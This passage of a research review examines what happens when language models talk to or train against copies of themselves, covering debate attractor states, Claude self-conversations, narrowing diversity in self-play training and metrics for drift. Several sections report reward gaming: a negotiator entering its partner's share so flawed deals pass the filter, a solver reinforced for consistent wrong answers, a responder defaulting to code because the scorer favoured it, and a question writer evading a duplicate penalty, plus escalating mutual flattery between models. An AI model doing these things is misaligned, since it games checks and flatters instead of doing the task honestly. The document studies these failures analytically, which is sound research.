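| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as evidence that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's, but the score can never be below 1. It is the average squared distance between two sets of points, divided by the spread of the first set. That average equals the first set's spread plus the average squared distance of the second set's points from the first set's centre, so the score is always 1 plus a number that can't be negative.

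Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. For example, if both have one endpoint at −1 and one at 1 on a line, each has a spread of 1, and the four squared distances between their endpoints are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Four of the eight models score below 2. The nearest neighbour of each is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are, on average, closer to the centre of that model's region than the model's own endpoints are.

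These regions could still be distinct, because a tight cluster can sit close to the middle of a loose one without mixing with it. The study's silhouette score compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping endpoints by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The first value is very unlikely to be due to chance, but small, so the end states seem to be broad, overlapping tendencies.

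### A fixed style would also form clusters

Clusters like these can form without an attractor that draws a conversation in step by step. If each model had its own writing style from its first reply onward, and nothing in the conversation changed it, each model's endpoints would still form a cluster. In the rule above, this corresponds to a = 0, where x jumps to 6 at once and stays there.

Ko and Geiping gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant" to test whether the assigned sides had caused the clusters. They also repeated some debates with three random seeds (starting values for the random choice of words). The models reached similar regions each time, so the debate roles and chance are unlikely causes. A fixed style could still be the cause, because it would produce the same results in both checks.

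The gradual separation is better evidence against a fixed style, unless it only reflects the opening statement that all the debates shared. Six of the eight models have the same initial spread (0.3132), which suggests that the first "turn" in that comparison was this statement and not a model's reply. If so, the last column of the table compares a prewritten text with the models' own writing, so it is weak evidence about whether the debates converged.

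The content of the messages did change during the debates, in ways it would not have if the models' style were independent of the conversation. A judge model rated agreement with the previous message on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Comments on the conversation itself grew from 7% to 48% of Claude Haiku's argumentative moves. For GPT-4o mini, social remarks with no argument in them rose from 2% to 51%.

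It is less clear that the debates had settled by turn 20, since on average they were still moving away from their original topic. By then, successive messages from the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models overlapped heavily in wording (0.67 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1), so these models may have reached a stable state. The overlap for Grok and Claude was only about 0.2, and they may have been in a temporary phase that would have ended in a longer debate.

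### Which model changes the other

The debates between different models show how much a partner matters. Ko and Geiping measured how far the two endpoints moved together:

C = 1 − (distance between endpoints in the mixed debate) / (distance between the models' self-play endpoints).

If partners had no effect on each other, C would average about zero or slightly less. It averaged 23.6% and ranged from −1.3% for Grok and Gemini Flash to 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Most pairs therefore became more alike but stayed distinguishable.

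A second measure shows which partner moved. If s_A and s_B are the two self-play endpoints and m is where A ended up after debating B, the pull on A is

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

A value of 0 means A did not move toward B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it covered the full distance. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Ko and Geiping read the high value as a sign that GPT-4.1 nano is especially easy to influence, but its only partner in the results was GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company.

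Chance alone can produce a positive α. If a model's self-play debate happens to end unusually far from the partner's endpoint, its next debate will probably end closer, even if the partner has no influence. But chance can't explain all of the results. For Gemini Flash, which had the most consistent endpoints, the published spreads suggest that chance would produce a pull toward Claude Haiku of less than 0.2, while the actual pull was at least 0.48.

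Ko and Geiping subtracted one partner's pull from the other's to see which model dominated. Haiku came out ahead of all five partners, although its lead over Qwen was within the margin of error. In a debate about phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation as well.

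Mutual praise can spread in the same way. In the school uniform debate between Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini, mild agreement and thanks grew into a loop of praise, as each reply gave the other model something new to thank it for. Such a loop needs both models to return the praise. Models were less agreeable when they debated Grok, which rarely agreed with any model, than when they debated their own copies.

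The models responded to their partners, so their style isn't completely fixed. But these results don't show whether a model returns to its usual end state once its partner's influence stops. To test that, researchers could let Gemini debate Haiku for ten turns, replace Haiku with a second copy of Gemini, and see whether the conversation moves back toward Gemini's usual end state.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

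The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on testing the model, published at its release in May 2025, describes the best-known end state. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In one example, the copies exchanged "Namaste" and then sent only stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]". Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

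Later accounts sometimes combine the two findings. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of the conversations went through the whole progression, but Anthropic gives that figure only for the discussion of consciousness and says "most" for the spiritual ending.

The conversations used similar vocabulary. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. Emoji use varied more. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, or about 3,000 in total, but 2,725 of these came from a single conversation.

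When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually said goodbye before any spiritual language or silence, which appeared mainly when the setup kept them talking.

The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, where about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended in lines modelled on Zen texts. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, published later in 2025, reports that spiritual statements were rare in 1,160 simulated interactions with each of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. Those tests used different scenarios and a different scoring method, so the lower frequency doesn't mean the behaviour had faded.

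### How the end state changed in later models

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares several Claude models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, again with instructions that left it free to do what it liked. The percentages below are shares of a model's conversations, and are included only where Anthropic's text gives them.

| Model | Most common topic | Frequent ending |
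|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Cosmic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

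No model from the 4.5 generation onward produced the spiritual ending. Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Emoji use varied even more, averaging 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1, 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

Most conversations between copies of Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but the copies could not end them. In one transcript, they wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised to let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanked it and made the same promise, and a turtle emoji followed. Simpler systems also produce endless farewells, but here the copies described the problem while it was happening.

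The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are some of the better evidence that where these conversations end up depends on the model. Ko and Geiping found that it commented on the conversation far more than the other models did, and Anthropic found that half of its open-ended conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. The two teams saw this tendency despite using different instructions, topics and measures.

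No Claude model in Anthropic's comparison ended all of its conversations in the same way. A figure such as 55% may mean that a model has several end states, or that some conversations needed more than 30 turns to reach the usual one. Bricknell (2026), cited by Ko and Geiping, found several distinct groups of end states in DeepSeek-V3 and could predict from the initial conversation which one would follow, as one would expect from a system with several attractors.

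It is unclear whether the newest Claude models still have such habits. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no section on self-conversations in its contents, and neither does the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Fading roles and two-step cycles

Assigning roles does not always stop chat models from falling back on their defaults. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two chat agents work on a task together, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Sometimes the agents swapped roles, and the one meant to follow instructions started giving them. Other pairs got stuck in loops of messages that made no progress on the task.

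A model can also drift from its role without swapping roles. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Li, Liu and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of self-chat. This shows that a model can lose its assigned personality quickly, but an attractor also requires different starting personalities to converge.

The clearest cycle comes from a task with only one model. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had a model paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output. The text settled into a stable cycle of two versions, each a paraphrase of the other. To take an invented example, "They postponed the meeting" might become "They put off the meeting" and then change back.

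Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the cycle to text in a model's input making similar text more likely. Paraphrasing involves no partner or personality, so feeding a model's output back into it can be enough to produce an attractor. But paraphrasing is a much narrower task than conversation, because each new version has to keep the meaning of the last. Ko and Geiping also cite Tacheny (2026), who found that the instructions strongly influence whether repeated processing narrows the range of texts or keeps producing new ones.

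### Four explanations

In the interview *Claude Finds God* (2025), Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish say the spiritual conversations surprised them, and they can only guess at the cause. Other writers have proposed explanations, each of which could account for part of the behaviour.

**Feedback amplifies a small bias.** Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the conversations to repeatedly asking an AI to reproduce its last image, which usually ends in grotesque caricatures of black people. A slight bias in each step builds up when every output becomes the next input. If each message were 10% warmer in tone than the one before, the warmth would about double in seven turns and grow 17-fold in 30. This fits the finding that copies of Claude that stopped after seven turns rarely reached the spiritual stage. But amplification alone only moves a conversation away from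 its starting point. The conversation reaches a stable end state only if something stops the growth, such as a limit on how ecstatic the messages can become.

**Preference training rewards agreement.** Developers train chat models on judgments of which replies people prefer, and researchers generally attribute the models' flattery and agreeableness to this training. A person who gets a compliment usually goes back to the task, but a second assistant may return it. This would explain the mutual praise in many debates, but not why Opus 4 turned to Sanskrit and silence or why Grok stayed argumentative.

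*The Void* (2025), an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, describes the assistant as a fictional character that developers never fully defined, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. When two assistants talk without a task, their most obvious common topic is what they are, and human writing contains plenty of material about machines that discover their own consciousness. The safety tests are harder to explain this way, because Claude had a task or a role in them and about 13% still reached the spiritual state. But if assigned roles fade as quickly as they did in Llama 2, Claude may have returned to its default character by then.

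**The copies have no reason or no way to stop.** Anthropic noticed that, without an outside goal, its models sometimes invented a small task but abandoned it within a few turns. They then either tried to end the conversation or drifted into repetition, but they had to keep talking because the conversation length was fixed. This explanation fits the early endings of Opus 4 and the failed goodbyes of Mythos Preview, but it doesn't predict which style will fill the remaining turns.

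Comparing Claude models helps to separate these explanations. All of them had to talk for 30 turns with open-ended instructions, but their endings ranged from cosmic affirmations to single emoji to arguments about how to finish. The models all lacked a stopping point, so that can't account for the differences, which probably come from training. It could still explain why so many conversations ended with little content.

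More specific experiments could test each explanation:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | Replace one copy with prewritten neutral messages | The other copy's tone stops escalating |
| Preference training | Compare the same model before and after this training | Mutual praise appears only afterwards |
| Incomplete character | Give both copies detailed characters unrelated to AI | The end state changes with the character |
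| No reason to stop | Let the copies choose when to end, then make them continue | The content deteriorates only after the ending they chose |

The experiment with neutral messages would not be conclusive, because it would also give the remaining copy no praise to return. A model that had only learned to reciprocate compliments would stop escalating too. Testing a model from before its preference training would help. If two copies of that model also escalate, but toward something other than praise, feedback drives the escalation and preference training affects its direction. The looping base models that Maiti and colleagues studied are weak evidence for this, but they were two different models, and the researchers tested neither after preference training.

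## Loss of variety in language models trained on their own games

When copies of a chat model talk to each other, many of their conversations can end in the same style, even without further training. Training a model on its own games can make whole conversations nearly identical. For example, in each of 500 negotiations, one player might ask "What matters most to you?", the other might name an object, and the first might reply "Then take that, and I'll have the rest." There would be almost no variety between the games, even though none of them would contain drift or loops.

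Entropy measures this kind of variety. If p(z) is the share of games in which a model sends the opening message z, the entropy of its openings is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z).

It is zero if the model always sends the same opening, and ln 4 (about 1.39 nats) if it uses four openings equally often. The total splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

Here X is the situation, such as the objects in the pool and their values. H(Z|X) is the variety that remains when the model plays the same game many times. I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the openings depend on the game. Suppose there are four kinds of game, all equally common:

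| What the model does | Total variety | Due to the game | Within one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a different opening for each kind of game | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Picks one of the same four openings at random in every game | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Always sends the same opening | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A list of openings would look the same for the first two models, although the second ignores what it is negotiating about.

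### Training on the best negotiations

In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 negotiated with its own copy and then trained on its above-average games, for up to ten rounds. The researchers compared three scoring rules. If X is a player's own points and Y its partner's, the player's reward was

X + λY.

With λ = 0, each player received only its own points, but both got nothing without a deal, so the game was semi-competitive. With λ = 1, both received the sum of their points, so the game was cooperative. With λ = −1, one player's gain was the other's loss.

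The researchers also had crowd workers play 1,175 games with the models. In the table, a deal is efficient if no other split would give one player more without giving the other less.

| Measure | Semi-competitive, before → after | Cooperative, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Score with its own copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Games with a deal, own copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
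| Games with a deal, people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Games with an efficient deal, own copy | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Games with an efficient deal, people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

After training, GPT-3.5's scores against copies of itself rose 14-fold in the semi-competitive game and 17-fold in the cooperative one. Its scores with people rose about 6-fold and 2.5-fold. The trained GPT-3.5 also outscored GPT-4 without this training, which averaged 4.3 and 8.8 when playing copies of itself.

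Most of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. The untrained model invented objects, broke the rules for proposals, and contradicted agreements it had just made. Training reduced the share of these inconsistent messages from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. In semi-competitive games with people, later versions scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.29 between training round and score), but the deals they reached were no better for the model (a correlation of −0.04 among games that ended in a deal).

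Training failed when the game was strictly competitive. Few games earned a positive score, so the researchers also kept games that scored zero but ended in a valid deal. The model learned to enter its partner's share as its own proposal. Suppose the players agree that one takes three books and the other takes two hats and a ball. If both enter the wrong share, the proposals still add up to the whole pool and the program accepts them. If only one does, both claim the same items and the deal fails. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

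This is the same kind of change as the swapped code in the two-button game, so it is closer to pragmatic drift than to loss of variety. But it also shows that when very few games pass the filter, a habit that happened to work in those games can become dominant.

### How the conversations narrowed

Semi-competitive dialogues grew shorter over the rounds, and the number of different words in 500 games fell. Cooperative dialogues grew longer, and their vocabulary held steady or grew. Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperative players gain by sharing everything they know, and the copies often revealed the exact value of each object. Semi-competitive players that argued for too long tended to lose track of the conversation and score zero, so the filter removed those games.

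Repeated filtering can turn a modest advantage into near-uniformity. Suppose a model opens half its games with a question and half with an offer, and the filter passes 60% of the games that open with a question but only 40% of those that open with an offer. If the next model copies the mix of openings in the games that passed, it opens with a question 60% of the time. The ratio of questions to offers grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, and after ten rounds questions make up 98% of openings.

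Chance can also remove rare strategies. GPT-3.5 initially reached a deal in only 6.8% of games, so no more than about 34 of the first 500 games could pass the filter. A strategy that appears in one game in 50 has a 50% chance of being absent from all 34. This bottleneck can't be the whole explanation, because the cooperative game started with the same one and its vocabulary didn't shrink.

The vocabulary count is a rough measure of variety, because shorter dialogues usually contain fewer different words. Some of the lost words may also have been names of objects that the untrained model had made up, and losing those would be an improvement. Variety can also fall while vocabulary stays stable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined models at several stages of ordinary post-training and found that the range of meanings in their answers narrowed while a measure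 of word variety stayed stable or rose. The cooperative copies could therefore have been repeating the same conversation even though they used more words.

### Is narrowing a fault?

Liao and colleagues point out that their models did well with people despite the narrowing, so the models may not need very diverse ways of communicating. This is reasonable for some tasks. A person who negotiates with the bot once never sees its other games, and a clear routine may be easier to deal with than a new approach each time. Some narrowing is also just the model making fewer mistakes.

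Yet the routine didn't earn all the points available. Only about half of the semi-competitive games with people ended in an efficient deal, as did 38% of the cooperative ones. A model that has stopped trying other approaches will have trouble finding better deals, because the filter can only select from what the model still writes.

There are also signs that a model can get worse with people while still doing well in self-play. The cooperative model's average score with people peaked at 11.6 before the tenth round. By the tenth, it reached a deal in only 64% of games with people, compared with 91% of games with copies of itself. Even the best possible deals average about 15 points in this game, so its average with people was probably below 10 by then. Some games with people failed because they didn't read the model's long messages in full.

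Another run had a similar result. The researchers first trained GPT-3.5 on semi-competitive games written by GPT-4 and then applied self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the model's score fell from 5.8 to 3.6 with people, but only from 5.8 to 5.6 with its own copy. Neither result shows that a loss of variety caused the decline. The model could also have picked up habits that worked only with its copy, and the 1,175 human games were spread over many versions of the model.

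*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested whether success requires so much narrowing, using small board games where a program can list all the best moves. Models trained to imitate good play often lost more variety than their accuracy required. Training on several of the best moves for each position, instead of just one, preserved some of that variety with similar performance. These models learned by imitation rather than self-play, but the negotiation experiment also trained its model to imitate the games that passed a filter, and that filter had no rule for keeping several good approaches.

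### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed a more damaging kind of narrowing when they trained small models with reinforcement learning on tasks that took several turns. These included choosing between two slot machines, pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban), crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping on a simulated website. At each turn, the model wrote some reasoning and then an action, and a program returned the new state.

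In the slot-machine task, the model at first produced varied reasoning about how the machines' names might relate to their payoffs. Later it produced nearly the same text every time. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces reasoning that happened to earn a reward, the model reuses it, and in the next round it trains largely on its own repetitions. Performance in the slot-machine and Sokoban tasks rose and then collapsed.

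They looked for warning signs in the variation in reward between attempts at the same task, the entropy of the model's output, and the size of the gradient, which sets how strongly training changes the weights. The numbers below are training steps.

| Task | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Drops at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Slot machines | Lowest at about 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
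| Sokoban | Collapses at about 10 | Collapses at about 10 | 110 |

Reward spread gave early warning in two of the three tasks. A drop in spread is ambiguous, though, because a model that succeeds every time also has no spread, and the frozen-lake model was performing almost perfectly when its spread dropped. Gradient spikes were a clearer sign, but by the time they appeared, the run usually could not recover.

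The spread of rewards matters because, if all 16 attempts at a task earn the same reward, each one equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the tasks where rewards varied most. In the frozen lake game, dropping the quarter of tasks with the least varied rewards kept training stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and dropping half prevented the collapse.

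Reasoning also became shorter. In Sokoban, it shrank from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 steps. A version that wrote no separate reasoning did about as well there, so the lost reasoning may have had little value. But in the slot-machine task, the version without reasoning succeeded 81% of the time, and the version with it succeeded 100% of the time.

### Varied text that ignores the situation

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that entropy can fail to reveal the problem. It describes "template collapse", where a model's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the task. The second model in the table of openings shows this pattern, with high variety within a game and mutual information near zero.

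To detect templated reasoning, they calculated how likely the model would have been to write each piece of reasoning for each task in a batch. If the reasoning responds to its task, the true task should usually be the most likely one. If the reasoning is a template, this method picks the right task out of 64 only 1.6% of the time, about what chance would give. During training, this score fell before performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, their best estimate of mutual information had a modest correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

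They trace the collapse to tasks where every attempt earns about the same reward. The reward then has little influence on the weights, while other parts of the training objective, such as the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, keep their full strength. These apply in the same way to every task, so they gradually erase differences in how the model responds to different tasks. To test this, they divided the tasks into four groups by reward spread and trained a separate model on each. Success and mutual information were both highest in the group with the widest spread and declined steadily toward the narrowest.

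Training only on tasks with a wide spread of outcomes raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on the frozen lake. The benefit disappeared when the researchers made the ice so slippery that outcomes were mostly luck, since the spread then reflected little about the model's choices. The explanation also suggests that using a KL penalty against language drift has a drawback, because the penalty may help make a model's text more uniform across situations. Removing the penalty in the original RAGEN experiments lengthened the period of stable training, which fits this explanation.

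In *Escaping the Echo Trap*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in models that repeatedly review their own answers. When a model can't improve an answer, it tends to copy its earlier reflection, which preserves the reward. Training then reinforces the copying, and the model stops trying new strategies. They attribute this to giving every step the same reward. If the first reflection fixes a mistake and the next two copy that reflection, all three get equal credit. To fix this, they arrange the attempts in a tree, which gives a better estimate of what each reflection contributed.

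The models in these three studies had no conversation partner. They responded to a program or to their own drafts, and nobody had to understand their reasoning. A human partner could reduce the loss of variety, since people walked away from the negotiating bots that kept rephrasing one demand. But a copy of the model that trains on the same games may learn to accept the repetition.

### Self-play that stops making sense

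In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. The model wrote its reasoning before each move, but the program used only the move to update the game. In some runs the reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters until the model answered with little more than a move such as "bet". The researchers call this "thinking collapse". The model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

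One possible explanation for the loss of variety is noise in the training signal. The two sides of a game often have unequal chances. Suppose the player who moves first averages +0.3 points and the other averages −0.3, so the model's average over both sides is zero. If training compares every result with zero, it tends to reinforce whatever the model wrote when it moved first and suppress what it wrote when it moved second, regardless of quality. These errors would cancel out over infinitely many games, but each training step uses a limited number, so they add noise.

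The remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each game and each side, equal to the running average of its results. In this example, a win then counts as 0.7 for the side that moves first and 1.3 for the side that moves second. With separate baselines, responses stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the reasoning average rose from 40% to 47%.

A model trained against a fixed version of Gemini seems to have learned to exploit its opponent, like the negotiating bots trained with a frozen partner. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than that of a model trained through self-play. Training on several games also helped. The model trained on all three beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 59.5% of games on average, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on one.

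Another self-play system produced nonsense of a different kind. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of Llama 3.2 3B write requests and another answer them. A separate model scored the answers, and the answering copy was trained to raise the score while the writing copy was trained to lower it. In some runs, the answering copy began replying to most requests in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help, because the scoring model rewarded it.

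The researchers added two safeguards. A KL penalty stopped the writing role from generating meaningless strings that were impossible to answer well. A frozen copy of the original model rated each exchange on seven criteria, including whether the request was clear and well structured and whether the user would probably like the answer. The researchers added this rating to both roles' rewards, which allowed training to continue more or less indefinitely.

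The safeguards seem to have reduced nonsensical requests but made the requests more alike. Kuba and colleagues report that the requests shifted toward a structured, orderly style, which probably explains why the model got worse at the kind of requests that chatbot users typically write. A rating that awards points for well-structured requests would encourage this style. Two of the published examples, one asking the model to build a submarine that runs on one scuba tank and the other to create a programming language in under 1,000 characters, begin with "Follow". Two examples can't establish a trend, but the researchers also call for more diverse requests.

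### Models that write each other's exercises

The same loss of variety affects systems in which one role writes problems and the other learns by solving them. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, R-Zero, which rewards the writer for maths questions that the solver answers inconsistently. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, but the writer can get around this by changing the story or by returning to questions from earlier rounds. For example, one question gives the number of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many rabbits and chickens there are. Another gives the number of vehicles and wheels and asks how many cars and motorcycles there are. Both require the same pair of equations.

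In R-Zero, the share of questions that GPT-4o judged duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The solver's average on maths tests peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Li, He and colleagues added a memory of all earlier questions and compared questions by translating each into a short program that solves it. Duplicates then fell from 59% to 53%, and the average kept rising, to 52.6 in the fifth round. The duplicate rates are high partly because GPT-4o was given strict instructions to count any two questions with the same core method as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. *OCNR* (2026) reports the same decline over repeated rounds and limits it with a detector that penalises problems too similar to those the solver has already trained on.

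*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of training data matters more than the reward. In its system, one role, the writer, produces a short Python program, and another, the solver, predicts the program's output. A filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward depends on either the true output or the agreement among its 16 attempts. The writer's reward rises when the solver fails, as judged against either the true output or the writer's own answer. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always output a single whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language.

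| Writer judged against | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own answer | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own answer | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
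| Own answer | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every combination improved with the filter on, but all of them failed in Python without it. Rewarding agreement is risky because the reward doesn't depend on whether the shared answer is correct. If 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and 6 give the right one, the wrong answer gets a reward of 0.625 and the right one 0.375, so training strengthens the mistake. Without the filter, rewarding solvers for the true output didn't help in Python either, because the training data filled up with programs whose output changes from run to run. The tiny language has no such programs, and solvers rewarded for the true output there stayed near their starting level.

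When the filter admitted just 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on test problems of the same kind withstood more leakage but had collapsed at 40%.

Variety still matters despite these results. R-Diverse avoided R-Zero's decline over five rounds by making the questions more varied, even though it still trained its solver on majority answers that no program checked. A filter for valid problems can also admit the same problem repeatedly, and Pu and colleagues found that even their stable runs stopped improving once the writer ran short of new valid problems.

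Such a filter is harder to build for conversations, because no program can run a negotiation twice and check that it means the same thing, but some checks are possible. In the strictly competitive negotiation game, the relaxed filter admitted any valid deal, including those where both players had entered the wrong share. Liao and colleagues already used GPT-4 to flag proposals that contradicted the preceding discussion, but only to analyse finished games under the other two scoring rules. Filtering with these flags could have kept many of the swapped proposals out of the training data, though it would have left even fewer games to learn from.

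## Measuring drift and repetition in transcripts

A self-play experiment can produce thousands of conversations, too many to read, so researchers summarise them with metrics. Different metrics compare the text with human usage, each turn with an earlier one, or each conversation with the rest.

### Text and human usage

The usual check for language drift is the perplexity of the messages under a reference model. Perplexity also depends on features that have little to do with drift. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Short passages had higher and much more variable perplexity than long ones. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77 and 188 separately, but 61 when joined. Removing the last punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. Chat messages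 are short and often lack a full stop, so a comparison between two sets of transcripts needs messages of similar length and punctuation.

The model under test can also score the text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares how well a model predicts its own messages with how well it predicts what people wrote at the same point. If it predicts its own text well and human text badly, it is consistent with itself but far from human usage. The perplexity figures for the negotiating bots that Lewis and colleagues trained measure how well the bots predicted human text.

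Word-frequency curves don't need a reference model. If r is a word's rank by frequency, Zipf's law says that its frequency is roughly

f(r) = C / r^α,

with α close to 1 in human text. At α = 1, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. At α = 2, it appears a hundredth as often, so a few words dominate. Heaps' law describes how the number of different words V grows with the total number of words n:

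V(n) = K × n^β, with β between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.6, ten times as much text contains about four times as many different words. In an exact loop, V stops growing.

Neither law depends on what the words mean, and Zipf's law doesn't depend on their order either. Shuffling the words in every message wouldn't change the frequency curve. If two bots use "red" for blue and "blue" for red, both curves can still look normal.

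Another approach compares whole collections of text. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) describes MAUVE, which uses GPT-2 to turn human and machine texts into vectors and compares the two distributions. The comparison can show that a model's messages differ from human ones overall, but not which messages cause the difference or whether a partner would misunderstand them.

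### One turn and the next

A negotiator might say "I need the hats and the ball" and then repeat the sentence with "please" at the end. In another game, it might follow the same demand with "Give me every hat plus that ball". The negotiator repeats its demand in both games, but measures based on words would rate the first game as much more repetitive.

Word-set overlap, also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of words that two messages share by the number of different words in both together:

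J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The original demand has six different words, since "the" occurs twice. Adding "please" makes seven, so the overlap is 6/7. The reworded demand shares only "ball" with the original, and the two together have 12 different words, so the overlap is 1/12. Counting "hat" and "hats" as the same word would raise it only to 2/11.

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in both messages in the same order, with or without gaps. If its length is L, a simple score is

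2L / (words in A + words in B).

This is the balanced form of ROUGE-L. *MSSR* (2026) uses a version that gives more weight to how much of the reference text the new text covers. BLEU can also compare turns, with the earlier message as the reference. The BLEU scores below use sequences of one and two words.

| Measure | Same demand plus "please" | Reworded demand |
|---|---|---|
| Word-set overlap | 0.86 | 0.08 |
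| Longest common subsequence | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| BLEU | 0.87 | 0 |

All three measures miss the reworded demand, and they also produce false positives. "I need the hat and you need the ball" and "You need the hat and I need the ball" propose opposite splits, yet their word-set overlap is 1 and their other two scores are 0.78 and 0.94.

Embedding distance is the measure most likely to catch the reworded demand. For messages with vectors a and b, it is one minus their cosine similarity:

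D = 1 − (a·b) / (|a| |b|).

The embeddings of the two demands should be close together because the demands mean the same thing, even though they share only one word. But Maiti and colleagues note that embeddings may obscure small differences, and in a negotiation a word like "not" can matter more than the rest of the sentence.

Embedding models can rate a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which has almost the same meaning as "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine models rated the first sentence as more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equally. The models did better on a larger set of sentences. When people rated a sentence and its paraphrase as nearly equivalent,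 the models put the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases. When people rated them as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

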